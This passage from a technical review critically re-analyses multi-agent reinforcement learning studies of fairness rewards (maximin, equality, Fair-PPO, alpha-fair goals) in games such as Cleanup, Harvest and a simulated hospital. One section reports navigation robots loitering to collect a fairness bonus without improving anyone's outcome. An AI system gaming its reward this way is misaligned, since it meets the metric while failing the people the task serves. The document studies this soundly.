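It is harder to explain why the maximin agents barely raised the minimum. Their signal registers only changes in the poorest agent's position, so it gives the other agents little guidance. It also excludes dead agents, so if the poorest agent dies early, the next-poorest becomes the one to help, while the dead agent's count stays low for the rest of the episode. If the reported minimum includes dead agents, this would explain the gains in the middle of the distribution.

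The signal and the table may also measure different things, since the signal depends on well-being and the table counts berries. In the RAWL-E experiments, the worst-off agent's well-being rose far more than the number of berries it ate.

The maximin society also lasted 12% longer than the egoist one. Dividing each group's average total by its average episode length gives 0.75 berries per step for maximin and 0.73 for egoists. Most of the extra berries therefore came with extra time alive, although eating more could also have helped the agents live longer.

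### Equal at the top or equal at the bottom

An equality reward has a simpler problem in games where agents can do equally well or equally badly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired agents with different moral rewards in three classic two-player games. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the experimenters repeated this 100 times with new seeds. If the players get $R_1$ and $R_2$ in a round, the equality agent's reward is

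$$1-\frac{|R_1-R_2|}{R_1+R_2}.$$

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. A lone defector gets 4 and its victim 1. The equality reward is 1 whether both cooperate or both defect, so it gives no reason to prefer the larger total. A maximin reward would be 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. (Tennant and colleagues did not train agents on the minimum.)

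By the end of training, many pairs of equality agents were defecting against each other. The last column below is an upper bound, calculated by assuming that all other pairs cooperated.

| Game | Total if both cooperate | Total if both defect | Equality pairs defecting | Equality pairs' average total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 8 | 2 | 40% | 5.6 |
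| Stag hunt | 10 | 4 | 48% | 7.1 |

Pairs of utilitarian agents, which learned from the sum of both payoffs, always cooperated. They achieved more equality than the equality agents, because some equality agents ended up exploiting cooperative partners.

Compared with selfish learning, the equality reward raised the total in the prisoner's dilemma and lowered it in the volunteer's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish pairs always defected, for a total of 4, while equality pairs averaged at least 4.5. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one cooperator is enough to avoid the worst outcome, both selfish agents defected at most a quarter of the time. Selfish pairs averaged a total of at least 5.9, which is more than the equality pairs could have reached.

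Tennant and colleagues attribute the equality agents' poor results to unfinished learning, since the agents slowly converged on cooperation in longer runs. But when both agents already defect, the equality reward gives them no reason to change. Adding an equally weighted reward for cooperating solved this problem, and the agents then cooperated with every partner, although selfish partners could exploit them.

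Against a selfish opponent, maximin and equality agents choose the same action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a utilitarian agent keeps cooperating and gets 1 while the selfish agent gets 4. An equality agent defects, so each gets 2 and the total falls from 5 to 4. A maximin agent would also defect, because that raises the worse-off player's payoff from 1 to 2.

### Adjusting the policies instead of the rewards

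A fairness objective can also act directly on the agents' policies. In *Egoism, utilitarianism and egalitarianism in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024), each agent learns from its own reward while a central "federation" keeps its policy close to two shared policies. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the requirement that every agent take part.

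The aim they set for agent $i$ in the earlier method, called D&F, is

$$J_i=J_i^{\text{ego}}+\lambda_u J^{\text{uti}}+\lambda_e J^{\text{ega}}.$$

The first term is the agent's own return, and the second is the return computed from the group's average reward. The third subtracts the average squared gap between each agent's reward and the group's average, summed over time steps with discounting. The experiments used $\lambda_u=1$ and $\lambda_e=0.1$, so the equality term had one-tenth the weight of the total-utility term.

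The agents learn from this sum only indirectly. The federation trains one policy for the average reward and another for equality. Each agent maximises its own return minus a penalty for the distance between its network's parameters and those of the two shared policies. The federation also moves the average-reward policy towards the agents' policies.

The 2025 paper adds two variants:

- In FPF (Flexible-Participation Federation), agents can stay out of the federation. Half of them took part in the experiments.
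- In LMF (Local Multi-Federation), there is no central policy. Agents in the same local group average their network parameters, or share the updates to them, while learning from their own rewards.

Dong and colleagues tested the methods in the three games that Jiang and Lu had used for FEN, and in Cleanup and Harvest with three and five agents. They measured equality by the coefficient of variation. The main text gives the results as curves and bars, without printed totals or significance tests, so it supports only a ranking:

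| Games | Total welfare | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | FPF and selfish agents highest, above FEN, SOTO and agents trained on the average | FPF and LMF less equal than SOTO and agents trained on the average |
| Matthew effect, manufacturing plant | Same ranking as in job scheduling | FPF and LMF about as equal as D&F |
| Cleanup and Harvest | FPF and LMF above inequity-averse agents and agents trained on the average or the minimum | FPF and LMF about as equal as D&F; selfish agents and agents trained on the average fluctuated widely |

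Dong and colleagues compared their own methods in the first three games. D&F had the highest total, and LMF came close. FPF was somewhat lower, with only half the agents taking part. Agents outside the federation earned less than those inside it, which Dong and colleagues present as a reason to join, but this gap is also a new source of inequality.

The formula may explain the weak result on equality in job scheduling. It compares rewards within a single time step, but only one of the four agents can use the server at a time. Taking turns therefore scores as unequal as one agent keeping the server throughout, and only an idle server counts as perfectly equal. Dong and colleagues suggest instead that greedy agents are hard to penalise without changing their rewards when there is only one resource.

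LMF's agents have no term for the total or for equality, yet they did about as well as D&F on both, which suggests that the fairness term was not essential in the other games. Averaging parameters makes agents behave more alike, as the fully shared network did for Grupen and colleagues' pursuers, and lets each agent benefit from what the others have learned. Testing D&F with $\lambda_e=0$ would show whether the equality term adds anything.

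### Paying everyone the minimum

Agents trained on the group's minimum reward failed to learn an efficient policy in both Jiang and Lu's ghost-catching game and Dong and colleagues' experiments with Cleanup and Harvest. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025) had much more success with this reward in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*.

Four agents collected food in a small room and could hand it to one another. At the end, all four received the same score, which was the group's average, minimum or maximum. Schossau and colleagues trained the agents in two ways, by simulated evolution over 50,000 generations and by reinforcement learning, and repeated each experiment 40 times.

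In groups of identical agents, and in groups under one central controller, rewarding the average and rewarding the minimum led to totals that were not significantly different. Rewarding the minimum led to more equal shares. Rewarding the maximum concentrated the food in one agent. In a second task, where agents had to cross an intersection, rewarding the minimum also gave more equal results and good group performance.

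Forty runs is far more than most of these experiments have, but the test could still miss a sizeable loss. Schossau and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and set the significance threshold at 0.001 to allow for ten comparisons. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the averages would have to differ by roughly 1.2 times the standard deviation across runs to reach that threshold. They also state in the paper's summary that the minimum reward beat purely selfish strategies, but none of the three schemes rewarded agents only for their own food.

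Aiming at the minimum caused no visible loss in total welfare in either Schossau and colleagues' experiment or Woodgate and Ajmeri's, while the egalitarian signal lowered the total in the berry game. But Woodgate and Ajmeri's maximin agents kept their own rewards, whereas Schossau and colleagues replaced each agent's reward with the minimum. With that replacement, the reward stays at zero while the poorest agent has nothing, so no agent gets any feedback, however much the others collect. This phase is short in a room full of food, but it could last longer in Cleanup, where no agent can eat until one of them has cleaned the river.

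## Fairness with a measured cost: a simulated hospital, a berry game and robot navigation

Woodgate and Ajmeri's egalitarian agents collected 5% fewer berries than selfish ones. Losses were much larger under other penalties on inequality. In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalised the gap between two groups instead of gaps between individual agents. Their fairest agents' total was a third lower in a simulated hospital, and an earlier version of the paper reports losses of about half in a berry game.

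### Gaps between groups

La Malfa and colleagues divide agents by a "sensitive attribute", such as an impairment that slows some of them down. The attribute should not affect how much an agent gets. They adapt three measures of group disparity from research on discrimination by algorithms:

- Demographic disparity is the difference between the two groups' average expected rewards.
- Conditional statistical disparity adds up that difference over subgroups that share some legitimate characteristic. In a hospital, it compares urgent patients who have an impairment with urgent patients who don't, and does the same at every other level of priority.
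- Counterfactual disparity compares each agent's expected reward with what it would get if everyone's attribute were reversed.

Group averages can hide inequality inside a group. If one slow agent picks 12 apples, the other slow agent picks none, and two fast agents pick 6 each, both groups average 6. The demographic disparity is therefore zero, although the Gini index is 0.375.

These measures also depend on scale. If every agent's harvest halves, the gap between the groups halves too, while the Gini index stays the same. Levelling down therefore counts as progress by these measures, even when the disadvantaged group loses half its harvest.

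### A penalty on past and expected gaps

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a standard learning algorithm that improves a policy in small, cautious steps. Fair-PPO, the method of La Malfa and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of this penalty from PPO's objective:

$$\alpha\,\left|\bar G_1-\bar G_0\right|+\beta\,\left|\bar V_1-\bar V_0\right|$$

Here $\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$ are the two groups' average total rewards in the last episode, and $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$ are the averages of the future rewards they expect. La Malfa and colleagues added the second, forward-looking part of the penalty because past rewards are a poor guide early in training and in games with a lot of chance. They tried all 25 combinations of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the two weights. With both weights at zero, Fair-PPO is plain PPO, so the baseline differs from the fair agents only in the penalty.

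It is unclear how the penalty changes behaviour. A network learns from how its objective responds to small changes in its parameters. Rewards from a finished episode don't respond to those changes, so the backward-looking part of the penalty, as written, has no effect on learning. The forward-looking part alters the estimates of future reward, which affects the agent's actions only indirectly. The code may apply the penalty differently. But in the paper's first version, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no clear trend as either weight rose. That would also happen if the differences between the settings were mostly due to chance in training.

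### Smaller harvests and smaller gaps

The berry game is a version of Allelopathic Harvest. Some agents prefer red berries and others blue. Agents can eat berries, ripen bushes, change a bush's colour or obstruct one another. Each colour's growth rate depends on how many bushes of each colour there are, so each side gains by filling the field with its own colour. Half the agents on each side can move only every second turn, and this difference in speed is the sensitive attribute.

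The first version of the paper gives averages over 1,000 test episodes for the four settings with the lowest demographic disparity. The last column below is the disparity divided by the average share of reward that the two groups kept.

| Weights (α, β) | Change in reward, fast agents | Change in reward, slow agents | Disparity | Disparity relative to reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25 | −56% | −53% | 0.23 | 0.51 |
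| 0.5, 0.5 | −52% | −50% | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 1, 1 | −47% | −47% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | −45% | −44% | 0.29 | 0.52 |

La Malfa and colleagues note with some surprise that both groups lost similar shares of their reward, since one might expect only the fast agents to lose. The penalty reduced the slow agents' reward by about half, although it should have helped them. Plain PPO does better on both the total and the minimum of the two groups' averages.

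Judging by the last column, the smaller gaps seem to mostly reflect smaller harvests. La Malfa and colleagues report that Fair-PPO cut demographic disparity by up to 50–60%, which implies a disparity of roughly 0.46 to 0.58 for plain PPO. The gap between the groups therefore hardly changed relative to what the agents collected. The 2026 paper found that Fair-PPO did not worsen the Gini index, which is consistent with this interpretation.

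The counterfactual penalty with weights of 0 and 0.75 raised rewards by 5% for fast agents and 18% for slow agents. This setting was one of the four fairest by the counterfactual measure, but its disparity of 0.41 was well above the lowest, 0.25. The setting with the lowest disparity reduced rewards by about 40%.

The 2026 paper also tested FEN and SOTO in the berry game. SOTO's balance of disparity and reward was about the same as Fair-PPO's. FEN had the lowest disparity of all the algorithms but by far the worst Gini index and the lowest average reward. Its agents concentrated on eating and eventually exhausted the berries. Both groups then had little to collect, so their averages stayed close even though individual agents were very unequal.

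### Patients treated in the hospital

In the hospital simulation, 300 patients arrive during a twelve-hour day. Three agents learn to run the hospital:

- The triage router sends each patient to one of six wards.
- The escort dispatcher assigns nurses and robots to patients who need help moving.
- The doctor manager moves spare doctors to crowded wards.

The penalty concerns the gap between patients with and without an impairment. The patients themselves do not learn. La Malfa and colleagues trained the agents for 2,000 simulated days and tested them on 500.

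| Algorithm | Patients treated per day | Disparity | Disparity per 100 patients treated | Sent to the right ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 6.4 | 6% |
| Fair-PPO (0.25, 0.5) | 105.84 | 6.62 | 6.3 | 6% |
| Fair-PPO (0.5, 0.25) | 68.69 | 5.31 | 7.7 | 4% |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 | 5.3 | 20% |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 3.8 | 28% |

The fairest setting treated 35% fewer patients than plain PPO and reduced disparity by 22%. A milder setting reduced disparity by 3% with almost no loss. Dividing disparity by the number of patients treated reverses the order, making SOTO the most equal and the "fairest" setting the least equal. This correction is rough because a patient's reward also depends on waiting time.

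SOTO treated 171 more patients a day than the fairest version of Fair-PPO and had a larger gap between the groups. That difference doesn't measure how many fewer patients are treated when the gap is narrowed, because SOTO also uses different networks and a different objective, and it learned to route patients much better. Plain PPO, which has no fairness term, treated fewer than half as many patients as SOTO and sent only 6% of its patients to the right ward. If each patient has one right ward, choosing among the six at random would be right about 17% of the time.

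Even the comparison with plain PPO is unreliable. When La Malfa and colleagues report disparities within priority levels, they list plain PPO at 63.85 patients a day instead of 105.92. The figures for the other two algorithms hardly changed, with FEN at 223.76 and SOTO at 239.95. In the conference paper, they do not explain why PPO's figure differs or say how many times they trained each algorithm.

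One plausible explanation is that the researchers trained plain PPO again for the second comparison, and that its training can end in either of two ways. All eight totals the paper prints for PPO, with or without a penalty, are either close to 106 or between 63 and 69. If this explanation is right, the 35% loss could come from one unlucky training run and have nothing to do with fairness. The fairest setting treated 8% more patients than the lower figure for plain PPO.

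The results within priority levels show almost no loss of welfare, but only a small gain in fairness. Three settings of Fair-PPO treated between 63.75 and 64.15 patients a day, about the same as plain PPO's 63.85. The sum of the gaps at high, medium and low priority was 1% to 4% smaller than with plain PPO. Most of the reduction came from low-priority patients, but the gap among medium-priority patients grew slightly in all three settings.

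### Robots that share the travelling

Another experiment shows more clearly how the same result can be a gain against one baseline and a loss against another. Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to spread out over a set of goals, one robot at each, while avoiding obstacles and one another. The total here is the robots' combined travel distance, so lower is better.

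During training, each robot gets more reward the closer it is to a goal that the program has assigned to it. Aloor and colleagues compared three ways of assigning goals:

- Random assignment picks the goals by lot at the start of an episode.
- Optimal assignment minimises the sum of the distances.
- Fair assignment minimises the longest distance that any robot has to go.

During training, the program recalculates the optimal and fair assignments at every time step. After training, the robots choose their own goals based on what they can see nearby.

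Suppose one robot is 1 metre from the first goal and 4 from the second, and another is 6 metres from the first goal and 8 from the second. The optimal assignment gives distances of 1 and 8 metres, for a total of 9 metres. The fair assignment gives 4 and 6 metres, for a total of 10 metres.

Aloor and colleagues measure fairness as the mean distance travelled divided by the standard deviation, which is the inverse of the coefficient of variation. In the example, this measure rises from 1.3 to 5 while the total distance grows by 11%. Their full method combines the fair assignment with a bonus at every time step, which is larger when the fairness measure is higher.

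They trained the robots in teams of three and tested them in teams of three to ten, with 100 episodes for each team size. The table compares the medians the paper reports for the full method, for robots trained on the optimal assignment, and for robots trained on the random assignment.

| Robots | Fairness, compared with optimal | Distance, compared with optimal | Fairness, compared with random | Distance, compared with random |
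|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +12% | −1% | +14% | −9% |
| 5 | +26% | +2% | +14% | −16% |
| 7 | +21% | +10% | +1% | −14% |
| 10 | +24% | +16% | −2% | −15% |

On average, the fair robots scored 21% higher on fairness than with the optimal assignment and travelled 7% further. Compared with the random assignment, Aloor and colleagues report a 5% gain in fairness and a 14% gain in efficiency, though the printed medians give about 7% and 13%. Whether fairness appears to conflict with efficiency or go together with it therefore depends on which assignment the same fair robots are compared with.

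The first comparison is the better guide to how much fairness reduces efficiency, because the optimal assignment is meant to minimize total distance. Random assignment ignores distance, so almost any sensible assignment would beat it. In teams of ten, only 79% of the robots trained on random assignment reached a goal of their own, compared with 96% of the fair robots and 94% of those trained on the optimal assignment.

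The fair team travelled 7% further on average, but the difference varied widely with team size. With three robots, it travelled slightly less than the team trained for the shortest total, which can happen because trained agents only approximate the best policy. With ten, it travelled 16% further. Aloor and colleagues print the average as "6.86±6%", but the second number reflects the spread between team sizes, not uncertainty about the result. They describe only one trained model of each kind, so it is unclear how much retraining the robots would change these percentages.

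### Loitering for fairness

Aloor and colleagues also trained robots on the fair assignment without the fairness bonus, which isolates the bonus's effect. Compared with the optimal assignment, the fair assignment alone raised fairness by 17% on average and distance by 4%. Adding the bonus brought these increases to 21% and 7%.

In teams of five, the bonus raised fairness by 8% and shortened the distance by 4%. In teams of ten, it lengthened the distance by 10% without improving fairness. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the robots which goals to head for, and the bonus helped only at some team sizes.

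The measure itself explains part of the extra travel, because a robot with an easy route can raise the fairness score by driving farther than it needs to. If the two robots in the example travel 1 and 8 metres, the first can make the distances equal by driving another 7 metres, which helps nobody. The score rises even if both robots waste the same distance. With 10 extra metres each, they travel 11 and 18 metres, and fairness increases from 1.3 to 4.1 although their distances still differ by 7 metres.

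Aloor and colleagues observed that robots far from their fair goals loitered in crowded environments with walls and obstacles. They did so to collect the fairness bonus, because the reward for reaching a goal was hard to get. This is another form of levelling down, because the robots equalise their efforts by increasing them.

In a related task, robots had to arrange themselves in a circle. Teams of three trained with the full method were 8% fairer than those trained on the optimal assignment and travelled 16% less. Teams of ten travelled 20% further and were slightly less fair.

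FEN's results in the navigation task show why distance alone is a poor measure of efficiency. Teams of three robots trained with FEN travelled 1.52 units, compared with 4.04 for the full method, but only 10% of FEN's robots reached a goal of their own.

### Changing the weight after training

Fair-PPO and the navigation robots must be retrained whenever the weight given to fairness changes. *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2026) separates learning from the choice of that weight. In its systems, each agent estimates the value of its possible actions, and a central program then selects the combination with the highest total value that the available resources allow. Ride-hailing companies match drivers with passengers in a similar way.

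The program maximises

$$(1-\beta)\,U+\beta\,F,$$

where $U$ is the estimated total utility and $F$ the estimated gain in fairness. In the main experiments, the measure of fairness is the variance of what the agents have accumulated, with a minus sign. Kumar and Yeoh compare three ways of learning the estimates:

- Joint optimisation learns the weighted sum as a single number, so $\beta$ is fixed in training.
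- Split optimisation learns $U$ and $F$ separately, so a user can change $\beta$ at any time.
- Fair-only optimisation takes an existing estimate of $U$ and learns only $F$. Here too, $\beta$ can change later.

Suppose one allocation has a utility of 10 and a fairness gain of 2, and another has a utility of 7 and a fairness gain of 5. The program chooses the first if $\beta$ is below 0.5 and the second if $\beta$ is above 0.5. Kumar and Yeoh prove that raising $\beta$ never makes the chosen allocation less fair if the estimates are exact and the agents look only one step ahead. In their experiments, this also held for agents that looked further ahead.

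All agents start an episode with nothing, which is perfectly equal, so under a reward based on variance, the first one to earn anything makes the distribution less fair. Agents could learn that it is safest for nobody to earn. To prevent this, Kumar and Yeoh start the agents off with small random amounts.

They trained five models for each method and weight in five games, three of them adapted from games Jiang and Lu used for FEN. For one selected weight per method and game, the table shows the total and, after the slash, the worst-off agent's outcome. In the first game, this outcome is the agent's share of the items.

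| Game | Joint | Split | Fair-only | FEN | SOTO (Gini weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased allocation | 58.3 / 0.16 | 63.7 / 0.12 | 63.4 / 0.15 | 60.0 / 0.15 | 60.2 / 0.15 |
| One job, no grid | 96.3 / 21.8 | 95.8 / 22.2 | 96.0 / 22.7 | 99.9 / 0 | 90.9 / 10.6 |
| One job on a grid | 88.4 / 17.0 | 88.6 / 18.1 | 61.7 / 13.1 | 94.9 / 0 | 80.6 / 4.9 |
| Manufacturing plant | 101.7 / 16.6 | 99.4 / 16.0 | 94.9 / 15.7 | 13.3 / 0 | 43.8 / 4.1 |
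| Matthew effect | 140.0 / 3.6 | 108.1 / 8.9 | 85.5 / 5.1 | 47.4 / 0.4 | 43.0 / 1.7 |

In the two simplest games, the rules alone determine the highest possible total, so calculating the loss from fairness doesn't require a trained baseline. In biased allocation, the program gives one item per step to one of five agents. The item is worth 0.2 to the first agent, 0.4 to the second and so on up to 1 for the fifth. Over 100 steps, always choosing the fifth agent yields a total of 100, while equal turns yield 60. Full equality therefore lowers the total by 40%, however well the agents learn. Split optimisation produced a total 36% below the maximum and gave the worst-off agent 12% of the items, compared with 20% under equal turns.

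When four agents share one job, as in Jiang and Lu's scheduling game, equality lowers the total very little. Each of the three handovers leaves the job idle for one step, so a fair division can reach a total of about 97 out of 100. All three methods came within about a point of that, and the worst-off agent got roughly 22 out of a possible 24. FEN's agents reached a total of 99.9, but the worst-off got nothing.

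The large lead over FEN and SOTO in the last two games is weak evidence about fairness, because Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt both algorithms to central allocation. They explain that this breaks an assumption the algorithms rely on to learn.

Because $\beta$ can be changed after training, the same trained estimates can be tested at different weights. A lucky training run therefore cannot explain a difference in total between two weights, as it could in the hospital results. In the Matthew effect, Kumar and Yeoh varied $\beta$ across its whole range for each split model. Raising $\beta$ lowered both utility and variance. Three trained models were enough to approximate the full trade-off curve, which would otherwise require a separate model for each point.

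The fair-only method was less reliable, probably because a high $\beta$ leads to situations that the existing utility estimate wasn't trained on. In the grid version of the job game, it had the lowest variance of the three methods (4.6, compared with 13.4 for split optimisation), so it was the fairest by the measure it learned from. But its total was 30% lower than split optimisation's, and its worst-off agent got 13.1 instead of 18.1.

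## Moving gradually from the sum to the minimum

Kumar and Yeoh could change the weight on fairness after training because a central program chose the allocation. In Cleanup and Harvest, each agent chooses for itself, so experimenters have to train a new group for every strength of fairness they test. The alpha-fair family of goals ranges from the sum ($\alpha=0$) towards the minimum. In theory, no goal can produce a higher total than maximizing the sum, but agents trained on a fairer goal have often collected as much in total, and sometimes more.

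### Altruism on a logarithmic scale

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, combine fairness with altruism. Agent $i$'s utility is

$$u_i=\log x_i+w\sum_{j\neq i}\log x_j,$$

where $w$ is its level of altruism, from 0 for a selfish agent to 1. (The paper calls this level $\alpha$, but it is not the $\alpha$ of alpha-fairness.) At $w=1$ all agents have the same goal, which ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 apple to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20, so an altruistic agent does most good by helping whoever has least.

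Xu and colleagues work out how much altruism makes cooperation stable in a two-player dilemma. Let $R$ be each player's payoff if both cooperate, $T$ the payoff of a lone defector and $S$ that of its victim. Against a cooperator, a player's utility is $(1+w)\log R$ from cooperating and $\log T+w\log S$ from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$w\ge\frac{\log T-\log R}{\log R-\log S}.$$

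In Tennant and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, $T=4$, $R=3$ and $S=1$, so the threshold is $\log(4/3)/\log 3\approx0.26$. Without the logarithms it would be $(4-3)/(3-1)=0.5$. The logarithms lower it because the victim's drop from 3 to 1 is a much larger proportional change than the defector's rise from 3 to 4.

Mutual defection can remain stable even when this condition makes mutual cooperation stable. Two defectors get 2 each in this game. A player facing a defector has a utility of $(1+w)\log 2$ from defecting and $w\log 4$ from cooperating, so defecting is better at every $w$ below 1. Two moderately altruistic learners that begin by defecting may therefore never stop. The threshold also depends on the absolute size of the payoffs. Adding 10 to every payoff raises it from 0.26 to 0.44, although the differences between payoffs stay the same.

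### 120 apples against 40

For games that unfold over time, Xu and colleagues replace the payoffs with each agent's expected return from the start of the episode. They tested the method in Cleanup, with seven agents and episodes of 100 steps. One group learned from the sum of the logarithms ($w=1$) and another from the plain sum.

By the end of training, the first group ate about 120 apples per episode, spread fairly evenly at roughly 17 per agent. The second group, trained on the sum, ate about 40. Only two of its agents learned to eat, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. Its Gini index was near 0.8, which means that one of the two eaters took about four fifths of the apples, if the other five agents ate none.

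Xu and colleagues don't state how many times they trained each group. The lines in their figures are rolling averages over 50 results, and the shaded bands span the lowest and highest results in the same window. The bands therefore show how much the harvest fluctuated during training but don't measure how much it would vary between repeated runs. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Cleanup, the standard deviation of selfish agents' totals between training runs was about as large as the mean. If the totals of agents trained on the sum vary that much, two single runs could easily differ by a factor of three.

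Luck is a less likely explanation for the similar result that Wei and colleagues obtained with ten runs per method.

### How agents trained on the sum fall short

An agent trained on the sum receives the same reward for a teammate's apple as for its own, whether or not it helped. If the harvests of seven agents vary independently and by the same amount, the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt7\approx2.6$ times that of one agent's harvest. An agent then needs about seven times as many episodes to detect that a change in its behaviour produced an extra apple as it would if rewarded only for its own harvest. Wei and colleagues mention the related "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns to do nothing because its unskilled early attempts would disturb a teammate that already performs well.

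Under the logarithmic goal, an agent's learning signal divides each agent's results by that agent's expected return. If an agent expects 1 apple and the other six expect 8 each, one of its own apples counts eight times as much as one of theirs. Random variation in the others' results then adds only about 5% to the noise, so the agent can quickly learn to pick apples.

In this version of Cleanup, too few agents picked apples, so an extra picker raised the total, and equality and a high total went together. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that apples grew too fast for seven agents to put much pressure on the supply, and they suggest a harder test with more agents and slower growth.

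Once all agents expect the same return, the logarithmic goal weights them equally, and the noise is as bad as under the plain sum. Lowering $w$ reduces the noise because each agent gives less weight to the others' results. The experiments fit this account. Among groups trained on the logarithmic goal, the one with $w=0.7$ ate the most, and the one with $w=1$ had the lowest total and the least equal shares. At $w=0.2$ the total also fell, which Xu and colleagues attribute to agents being less inclined to coordinate the cleaning. The Gini index stayed between 0.05 and 0.2 in all these groups. With a second, less stable learning algorithm, $w=0.5$ did best, but sudden collapses during training make those results hard to interpret.

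Only the group with $w=1$ was trained on Nash welfare itself, but groups with a partly selfish goal achieved a higher total and more equality. So when training is imperfect, the goal agents are trained on is a poor guide to the results they achieve.

Training was also short, at 300,000 time steps, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the networks) shrank to a hundredth of its starting value. The agents trained on the sum levelled off at a harvest of about 40 apples, but perhaps only because they had almost stopped learning.

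### Turning alpha from 0 to 1.5

In June 2026 the same four researchers published a method that covers the whole alpha-fair family. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give all agents the shared goal

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i U_\alpha(\nu+V_i)\Big],$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return from the start of the episode and $U_\alpha$ is the alpha-fair formula applied to one agent. The small constant $\nu$, set to 0.1 in the experiments, keeps the expression positive.

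The agents learn from a "fair advantage". As in alpha-fair SOTO, it adds up the agents' advantages $A_i$ (estimates of how much better an action is for agent $i$ than usual), each divided by that agent's expected return to the power $\alpha$:

$$A^F=\sum_i\frac{A_i}{(\nu+V_i)^\alpha}.$$

Suppose one agent expects 8 apples and another expects 2. The table omits $\nu$. Its last column shows the fair advantage of an action that leaves the richer agent with 3 fewer apples and the poorer one with 1 more.

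| $\alpha$ | Weight of the richer agent | Weight of the poorer agent | Ratio | Fair advantage of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 4 | +0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 8 | +0.22 |

At $\alpha=0$ and 0.5, the agents learn to avoid the action. At $\alpha=1$ and above, they learn to repeat it, although it lowers the total by 2 apples.

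The agents update their policies one after another in random order. Each accounts for the changes just made by the agents before it, and none may change its policy much in one step. Xu and colleagues prove that under these rules the shared goal never falls, and that any policies the agents settle into are a Nash equilibrium. The method they build on has the same guarantee for the plain sum, so the guarantee can't explain why a fair goal would lead to a higher total. The equilibrium may also be a poor one. The proof assumes that agents observe the full state of the game and that rewards are positive, and the experiments only approximate its update rule.

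### Little left to gain

Xu and colleagues tested $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Harvest and Cleanup. They used two versions of the algorithm, one that directly limits how far a policy may move and one that clips large updates. They compared each version with baseline agents that used the same algorithm to learn from the sum.

In Harvest, the fair agents had a lower Gini index than the baseline and ate slightly more apples. In Cleanup, they were also more equal but ate barely more apples. A higher $\alpha$ generally made the outcome more equal, except with the clipped version at $\alpha=1.5$ in Harvest.

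These gains are much smaller than the earlier factor of three. In the earlier paper, Xu and colleagues had suggested giving the agents trained on the sum a newer algorithm, and named one of the two used here. With a newer algorithm, those agents did nearly as well as the fair ones. The comparison between the papers is loose, because episodes were five times as long in the second. But other measurements also suggest that the agents trained on the sum had largely solved both dilemmas. In Harvest, they learned to keep apples growing until the end of the 500-step episode. In Cleanup, agents ended up taking about 200 cleaning actions per episode under every algorithm. This left little room for a fair goal to raise the total.

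When retrained for comparison, the fair agents from the earlier paper did better in Cleanup than agents using the new method. In Harvest, they matched the new method's direct-limit version on both total welfare and equality. The new method's guarantee of steady improvement, which the earlier agents lacked, therefore brought no visible advantage in these games.

Xu and colleagues conclude that their method achieves "significantly better fairness", but neither the main text nor the appendix on the experiments reports a statistical test or the number of training runs. The paper presents totals and Gini indices only as curves. These are rolling averages over 100 values, and the bands again show the lowest and highest values in the window.

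Some settings also differ between values of $\alpha$. With the clipped version in Harvest, agents at $\alpha=1$ and 1.5 had a higher learning rate than the baseline. The direct-limit version in Harvest gives the cleanest comparison because its settings were identical for every $\alpha$.

### The worst learner's influence

Performance fell markedly during tuning when $\alpha$ was above 1. In Cleanup, the total of the clipped version at $\alpha=1.5$ dropped steeply during training.

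Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weights. As $\alpha$ rises, agents with high returns come to contribute almost nothing to the fair advantage, so the whole group learns mainly from the results of the worst-performing agent. If that agent explores badly or gets stuck, everyone's learning becomes erratic.

With $\nu=0.1$, if one agent's expected return is 8 apples and another's is 0, the poorer agent's weight is 9 times the richer one's at $\alpha=0.5$, 81 times at $\alpha=1$ and 729 times at $\alpha=1.5$. A neural network estimates these returns, so its errors also affect the weights. At $\alpha=1.5$, estimating the poorer agent's return at 0.2 apples instead of 0 cuts its weight to about a fifth.

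The theory implies that agents should then learn in smaller steps. The penalty the proof puts on large policy changes contains a term proportional to $\alpha\nu^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which is 30 times as large at $\alpha=1.5$ as at $\alpha=0.5$. In Cleanup, Xu and colleagues set the direct limit on policy changes for $\alpha=1.5$ to a tenth of the limit for the other groups. They say smaller steps partly solve the problem, and they also propose freezing the best learners while the worst improve.

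A moderately fair goal can help learning by giving an agent that has fallen behind a clearer signal about its own actions, but a very fair goal can hinder learning because the agents that have learned something useful barely count. This may explain why Jiang and Lu's agents caught only 18 ghosts when trained on the minimum, which is the limiting case. A drop in total welfare at high $\alpha$ may therefore reflect failed training rather than a tradeoff between fairness and total welfare.

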